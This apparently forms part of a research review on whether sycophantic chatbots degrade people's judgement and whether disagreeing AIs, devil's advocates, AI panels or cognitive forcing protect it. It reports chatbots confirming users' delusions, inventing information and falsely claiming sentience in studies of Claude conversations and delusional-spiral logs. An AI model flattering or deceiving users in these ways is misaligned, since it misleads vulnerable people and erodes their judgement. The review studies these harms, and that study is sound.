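Fang and colleagues randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what kind of topic they discussed. They reported some small differences between these groups after adjusting for the time people spent with the chatbot. That adjustment could bias the comparison, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The trial is therefore weak evidence that chatbots cause dependence, and it did not measure judgement.

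### When people learn an AI's bias

Experiments in which the AI was biased rather than agreeable provide stronger evidence of build-up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time.

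The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these judgements. It classified 65% of new sets as sad, turning a slight human bias into a large one.

A program can enlarge a small bias in the human judgements it is trained on. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the judgements used as training labels are random except that 53% of them say "sad". The faces then give no clue to the label, so the program matches the most labels by answering "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a program on labels like these, it did that. When they used accurate labels with a 3% bias, the faces did help predict the labels, and the program did not enlarge the bias. Real human judgements fall between these two cases.

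Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces with the biased program. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could then change theirs. Their answers showed no overall bias before they used the program. In their initial answers, they called 51% of the sets sad in the first 50 judgements with it and 61% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the program's answer for each set, so they had learned its bias rather than merely copied it. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such change.

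Learning from an AI can also improve judgement. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their estimates became more accurate after practice with an accurate algorithm, and more biased after practice with one whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high. In follow-up experiments, both effects grew with use. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

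These experiments come closer than any others to showing that an AI makes judgement progressively worse, but they tested a biased AI rather than a sycophantic one. The program gave everyone the same answer, whatever they thought, and influenced them by disagreeing. People changed their answer in about a third of the cases where it disagreed and almost never when it agreed. A sycophantic program would have said "happy" to everyone who said "happy". It could make people surer of their answers, but it would have no bias of its own to pass on.

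*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of risks to mental health, cites this work, along with the experiments on flattery, as evidence of feedback loops. The work is good evidence that people absorb an AI's systematic errors, but it does not show that agreement has the same effect.

In an additional experiment, Glickman and Sharot let people reconsider their answers without any AI, and people changed about 4% of their answers. Those whose AI program had just agreed with them changed only 0.3%. Agreement seems to have stopped people from thinking again, though we don't know how many of the changes would have been improvements.

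The experiments may also help explain how models become sycophantic. If users' ratings are noisy but lean slightly towards replies that take their side, a model trained on those ratings could exaggerate the preference, much as the program exaggerated the tendency to see sadness. The experiments with faces did not test this.

Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted, but Vicente and Matute did, in a study described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, a task they could do well without help. Some worked with an AI that made obvious, systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors after the help ended. This is evidence of drift, since people who had been able to judge correctly now judged worse on their own. The cause was again an AI that contradicted the evidence in front of them, rather than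 one that deferred to their opinion. In the later experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people picked up less of an AI's bias if they had been warned that it could be wrong.

People can also pick up social biases from an AI. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after seeing pictures of financial managers by Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew white men 85% of the time. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports several experiments in which a simulated AI that shared people's stereotypes strengthened them.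 In hiring experiments cited by *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people working with a moderately biased AI adopted its racial preferences almost exactly.

The effect of sycophancy did not grow over the economic tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann studied. Their ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite leanings by 0.18 standard deviations in the earlier tasks and 0.24 in the later ones. The more sycophantic version left it unchanged in the earlier tasks and narrowed it by a negligible 0.07 in the later ones.

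### Records of real conversations

Trial participants talk to a chatbot because researchers pay them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people do of their own accord, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read and sort the conversations. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user comes to believe something false, makes moral judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values.

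About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of giving the user false beliefs, for instance because the AI confirmed a delusion or invented information. In about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider this a minimum, because people who are misled seldom come back to say so. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software.

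The AI most often put users' beliefs at risk through sycophantic approval, and rarely through outright invention. In most groups of conversations that carried this risk, the risk grew as the conversation went on. A user might mention a suspicion about a colleague, receive confirmation and return with a larger suspicion. This looks very much like the loop in which a belief and its affirmation strengthen each other. The risk mostly did not grow in conversations where users asked the AI for moral verdicts, even though they kept asking who was in the right.

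However, long conversations are a biased sample. Users whose suspicions were confirmed may have kept talking longer than those who met a firm objection. Escalation would then be common in long conversations even if it was rare among all users who voiced a suspicion. Sharma and colleagues also relied on a language model's summaries of groups of conversations, and found that these were not always faithful.

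The researchers expect repeated harm to compound, because acting on a false belief changes a person's circumstances to reflect it. For example, a man who leaves his job over an imagined conspiracy has fewer colleagues who could correct him. But the researchers examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next, so their data can show a belief growing within a conversation but not whether judgement declines over months.

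Sharma and colleagues did find a rise over time in a different set of records, more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose most sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. Each month's records came from different conversations and probably from different people, so the rise does not mean that individual users were getting worse. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or those with troubles may have started to rate more conversations. The rise also roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. The researchers could not say which of these explanations was right.

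Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried a risk, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but less often when they had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it. People evidently notice when a message goes wrong but are often content with a false belief. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people without feedback did not learn which assistant was misleading them.

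### Delusional spirals

The most alarming reports concern people who, like the accountant Eugene Torres, became convinced of something fantastic after long conversations with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 19 such people, which contain 391,562 messages, or more than 20,000 per person on average. Some of the cases were very serious, and one user died by suicide.

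An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed love or friendship. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

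None of the trials involved nearly this much use. In the three-week trial of sycophancy, each participant had at most 240 turns of conversation with the AI. The trial's reassuring result for humility is therefore weak evidence about someone who exchanges thousands of messages with a chatbot, as are these cases about someone who asks it for advice a few times a week.

The records of the 19 users are also case reports rather than a representative sample. Moore and colleagues invited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, found many of them through a support group, and left out records that showed no sign of delusion, which is why all 19 had delusions. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these users' chatbots were more sycophantic than those of people who talk to chatbots just as much and stay well.

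Some of these users might have developed delusions without a chatbot. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and in 1919 a psychiatric paper described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike that machine, a chatbot answers and can confirm the delusion. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot led even a perfectly rational simulated user into false certainty, so a delusional spiral doesn't have to begin with an illness. But a simulation can't show how often this happens to real people.

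The other evidence can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users either. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. That review can't give a rate, because patients don't always mention their chatbots and psychiatrists see only people who are already unwell. The figure of one in 1,300 Claude conversations is not a rate of delusion, because it counts conversations rather than people and includes cases in which the AI made something up. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to follow a large group of ordinary users from before they began to use chatbots heavily, and compare them with similar people who did not.

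## Whether an AI that disagrees would protect judgement

If people's judgement suffers because chatbots agree too readily, a chatbot that disagrees should protect it. Developers could build one in several ways. When the tenant says he plans to withhold his last month's rent, a chatbot could object only because his lease forbids it. It could argue against whatever he proposed, even a plan to pay on time. Or it could ask him what he thinks the lease allows, and wait for his answer before giving its own.

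The chatbot needs the right answer in order to object only when he is wrong. It can argue against every plan, or wait for him to commit himself, without any information about leases. Those two remedies are therefore easier to build, but it is less obvious that they would help.

### Why constant disagreement is uninformative

A chatbot that objects to everything has the same defect as one that approves of everything. It gives the same verdict on all of a user's ideas, so it can't help her tell the good ones from the bad ones.

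Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. After each answer an adviser either objects or agrees. If she knows the adviser's habits, she can work out how likely she is to be right:

odds after an objection = odds before × (how often it objects when she is right ÷ how often it objects when she is wrong)

| Adviser | Objects when she is wrong | Objects when she is right | Chance she is right after an objection | Chance she is right after agreement |
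|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0% | – | 70% |
| Usually agrees | 20% | 2% | 19% | 74% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 37% | 90% |
| Usually objects | 90% | 60% | 61% | 90% |
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | 70% | – |

With an adviser who always objects, the ratio is 1, so an objection should not change her confidence in her answer. If she changed her answer after every objection, she would be right 80% of the time with the discerning adviser but 30% with the one who always objects. She would do better with the adviser who usually agrees (75%) than with the one who usually objects (55%), because someone who seldom objects probably has a good reason when they do.

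This calculation covers only the adviser's verdict. An adviser who always objects may still give someone a reason they hadn't thought of, which they can judge on its merits. The case for constant disagreement therefore depends on whether people who hear the other side think harder about it, or just defend what they already believed.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

Psychologists studied this question long before chatbots existed, because organisations sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate and argue against the favoured plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk concluded that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. He found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions and debate the two. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity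 in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also preferred a low award. In some groups, a third person argued for a high award. Some participants understood this was his real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments either way. Participants then listed their thoughts.

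The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter again did better than a devil's advocate, whether or not people knew what the advocate really thought.

Nemeth's results are compatible with Schwenk's because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with an expert's recommendation, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Assigned dissent can be better than no dissent but worse than sincere dissent.

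One explanation, from the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. Another, suggested by the table, is that sincere disagreement from a colleague who has studied the same case is some evidence of a mistake, but if the experimenter told him to disagree, his position is no evidence and only his arguments count. According to the same interview, a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a dissenter who is wrong can free others to say what they think.

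A user who switches on a "challenge me" setting knows that she asked for the objection. Nemeth's evidence suggests that she may respond by defending her plan more carefully. She may take an objection more seriously if it comes from a chatbot that has agreed with her before. It probably doesn't matter much whether a language model can sincerely believe anything, as long as its objections depend on the merits of her plan and she knows that they do.

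### AI devil's advocates and panels

An AI could still be a more convenient devil's advocate than a person. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and that constant opposition strains relations within a team. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged teams predicting risks. The teams examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under the right conditions. But arguing more fluently does not solve Nemeth's problem, because the teams still know the AI would have argued against any conclusion.

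Another approach is to consult several AIs that answer independently, so that any disagreement between them is real. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

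People who consulted three AIs were right more often than those who consulted one in the income task (74% against 71%) and the dating task (68% against 64%). The difference in the reoffending task could have been due to chance. Consulting five AIs was not significantly better than consulting one in any of the three tasks.

Disagreement among the AI advisers made people more likely to keep their own answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. In the income task, participants whose correct answer conflicted with the majority of three AIs kept it 21% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 60% of the time when one dissented. But when the participant was wrong and the majority was right, a dissenting AI cut the share who accepted the correction from 90% to 46%. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba think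 the near-even split confused people.

The researchers didn't assign these splits at random. The AIs presumably disagreed more often about difficult cases, where people may have behaved differently anyway. The AIs also couldn't see the participant's answer. But if the tenant describes his plan to three sycophantic chatbots, all three may approve of it, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

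### Committing to an answer first

Some researchers try to make people think before they accept an AI's advice, using methods they call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others, depending on their group, had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see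 the suggestion.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing prevented some of the mistakes people made by following it, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. It made almost no difference to overall performance. The figures imply that people with cognitive forcing were right slightly less often when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. As with the panels, greater independence led people to reject some good advice.

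The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues did not test participants without the AI afterwards, so the results concern how people use advice, not whether their own judgement improved.

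Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 people in which three cognitive forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. According to the paper, no known study had tested cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in a long conversation with an AI.

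The simulated AI in the meal experiment gave the same suggestion whatever the participant had chosen, but if the tenant types his answer into a chatbot first, the chatbot can agree with it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the sycophantic chatbot caused harm after students had written down their own theories. Committing to an answer first may therefore make the tenant less likely to let the chatbot think for him, but also make sycophancy worse. He could avoid this by writing his answer on paper and asking the chatbot a neutral question.

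### Umpires who know a machine may overrule them

None of these experiments measured people's unaided judgement after they stopped using the AI. Professional tennis records come closer, because umpires made their calls before a machine checked them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have it reviewed by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If the umpire was wrong, everyone in the stadium saw the error on a large screen.

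*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye had also recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could score the umpires' original calls in both periods.

Almog and colleagues found no sign that umpires took less care once a machine could correct their mistakes. Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the estimated error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, about 8% of its earlier level. This drop could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that umpires became more accurate overall.

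The kind of mistake umpires made changed more clearly. Before review was introduced, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and this rate then rose by 8.6 percentage points. The rate at which they wrongly called "out" balls that landed up to 20 mm inside fell by 4.1 points. Almog and colleagues think umpires were avoiding the more embarrassing mistake. The point is over if Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, but if it overturns an "out" call, the umpire has already stopped the rally and must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which invites another argument.

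After a public reversal, umpires were also less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close calls in that match, and the change was larger when they had wrongly called a ball out. They evidently learned from the correction, but part of what they learned was which errors would cause them trouble. Similarly, a person whose AI challenges only her risky plans may become more timid without becoming a better judge of risk.

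The tournaments did not adopt review at random. Among only the events that appeared in both periods, the change in the kind of error was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The umpires also knew that review might follow each call, so their original calls show how people judge when they expect correction, but not how well they would judge if Hawk-Eye were removed.

### Go players after AlphaGo

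The best evidence that a machine's corrections can improve unaided judgement comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Professionals now train with programs that are stronger than any human, but they are not allowed to use them during official matches, so their moves in those matches show how well they play alone.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players between 2014 and 2020. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. This loss barely changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when players could study only the moves AlphaGo had made. It fell markedly after October 2017, when programs that players could run themselves became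 available.

These programs scored every move and showed how the game would have continued after an alternative, so a player could try his own idea and see how much worse it was. Players improved mostly in the first 50 moves of a game. Players who had no access to the programs because they were doing military service did not improve, which makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

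*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. It used 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. It also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and in positions so far into the game that hardly any player could have seen them before. Players also departed from known sequences earlier. Before 2016, new moves were on average clearly worse than familiar ones, but afterwards most of that gap disappeared.

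*Computers and chess masters* reports research by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the complexity of professional games by how many unresolved fights depend on one another at once. Complexity increased between 1980 and 2026, but the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo. Earlier, weaker programs may have contributed, or professional play may already have been changing for other reasons.

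Go is unusually well suited to learning from AI. The programs are far better than the players, and they score every move without being influenced by the player's opinion. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* adds that the later programs learned without studying human games, so they could expose errors that all the experts shared. A chatbot asked about a quarrel with a sister has none of these advantages. The Go results show that people can become better judges with accurate and detailed correction, but not that disagreement alone would have the same effect, since a program that criticised every move would have taught the players nothing.

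### What people choose

An AI that disagrees can protect people's judgement only if they use it. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. They didn't know which was which, and the order varied. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

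People who chose the flattering AI mostly said that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI more often called theirs objective. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that companies can solve the problem by letting users pick a conversational style, because many would pick flattery.

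This may still be compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic version, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer an ordinary chatbot with its usual amount of approval. If people like roughly that amount, as the ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment also suggest, they could reject extra flattery and still choose a sycophantic AI over one that gives no approval.

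The topic probably matters too. Someone dividing money between savings and shares wants a good result, while someone describing a painful argument may mainly want to feel understood. Even for personal problems, 45% of participants in the choice experiment did not pick the sycophantic AI.

Being challenged may be less unpleasant over time than people expect. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's emotional wellbeing did not differ whether their AI flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. But people whose AI flattered them felt better after each conversation and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. An AI that gives better advice could therefore do less good if people are less willing to act on it.

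### When the objection is wrong

A chatbot that disagrees more often will also be wrong more often when it disagrees, unless it has become better at spotting mistakes. How much this matters depends on how accurate the user is. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and makes its mistakes independently of the user. If a novice is right half the time, the AI will be correct in 80% of their disagreements. If an experienced lawyer is right 90% of the time, she will be correct in 69% of her disagreements with the AI. Deferring to the AI could therefore improve the novice's decisions but make the lawyer's worse.

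People don't reliably tell good objections from bad ones. Some give up correct answers when an assistant they have learned to trust disagrees, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Others dismiss good objections, like the student with the overfitting program. More disagreement would probably increase both errors, because people would have more objections to wrongly accept or dismiss.

An AI that argues with people can also spread its own opinions. A sycophantic AI repeats each user's own views, so users at least make different mistakes. If one company's model pressed the same view on millions of people, they could all come to share its mistakes. In experiments by Glickman and Sharot, a biased program influenced people by disagreeing with them, and they absorbed its bias. This risk is greatest on political and moral questions, where nobody can score a model's accuracy as they can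 a Go program's. On such questions, a chatbot might do better to supply the missing point of view, such as how a quarrel looked to the user's sister, and leave the verdict to the user.

### What developers have changed

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and then said it would test new models for sycophancy before releasing them. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Some users found the new model cold and asked for the old one. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer.

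Warmth and candour may be hard to combine. Ibrahim and two colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Anthropic had the opposite problem with Claude Sonnet 5, which became less sycophantic but slightly more of a "wet blanket".

Companies have also tried to make people do more of the thinking. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints before it explains an answer. This resembles the tutor that protected pupils' test results in Turkey, but students can switch study mode off if they want the answer.

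The wide gaps between models' Pander Scores suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably. But a model that holds its position helps the user only if that position is right. Developers mostly publish measurements of what their models write. To find out whether less sycophantic models protect judgement, they would have to follow users over time and test their judgement without the model.
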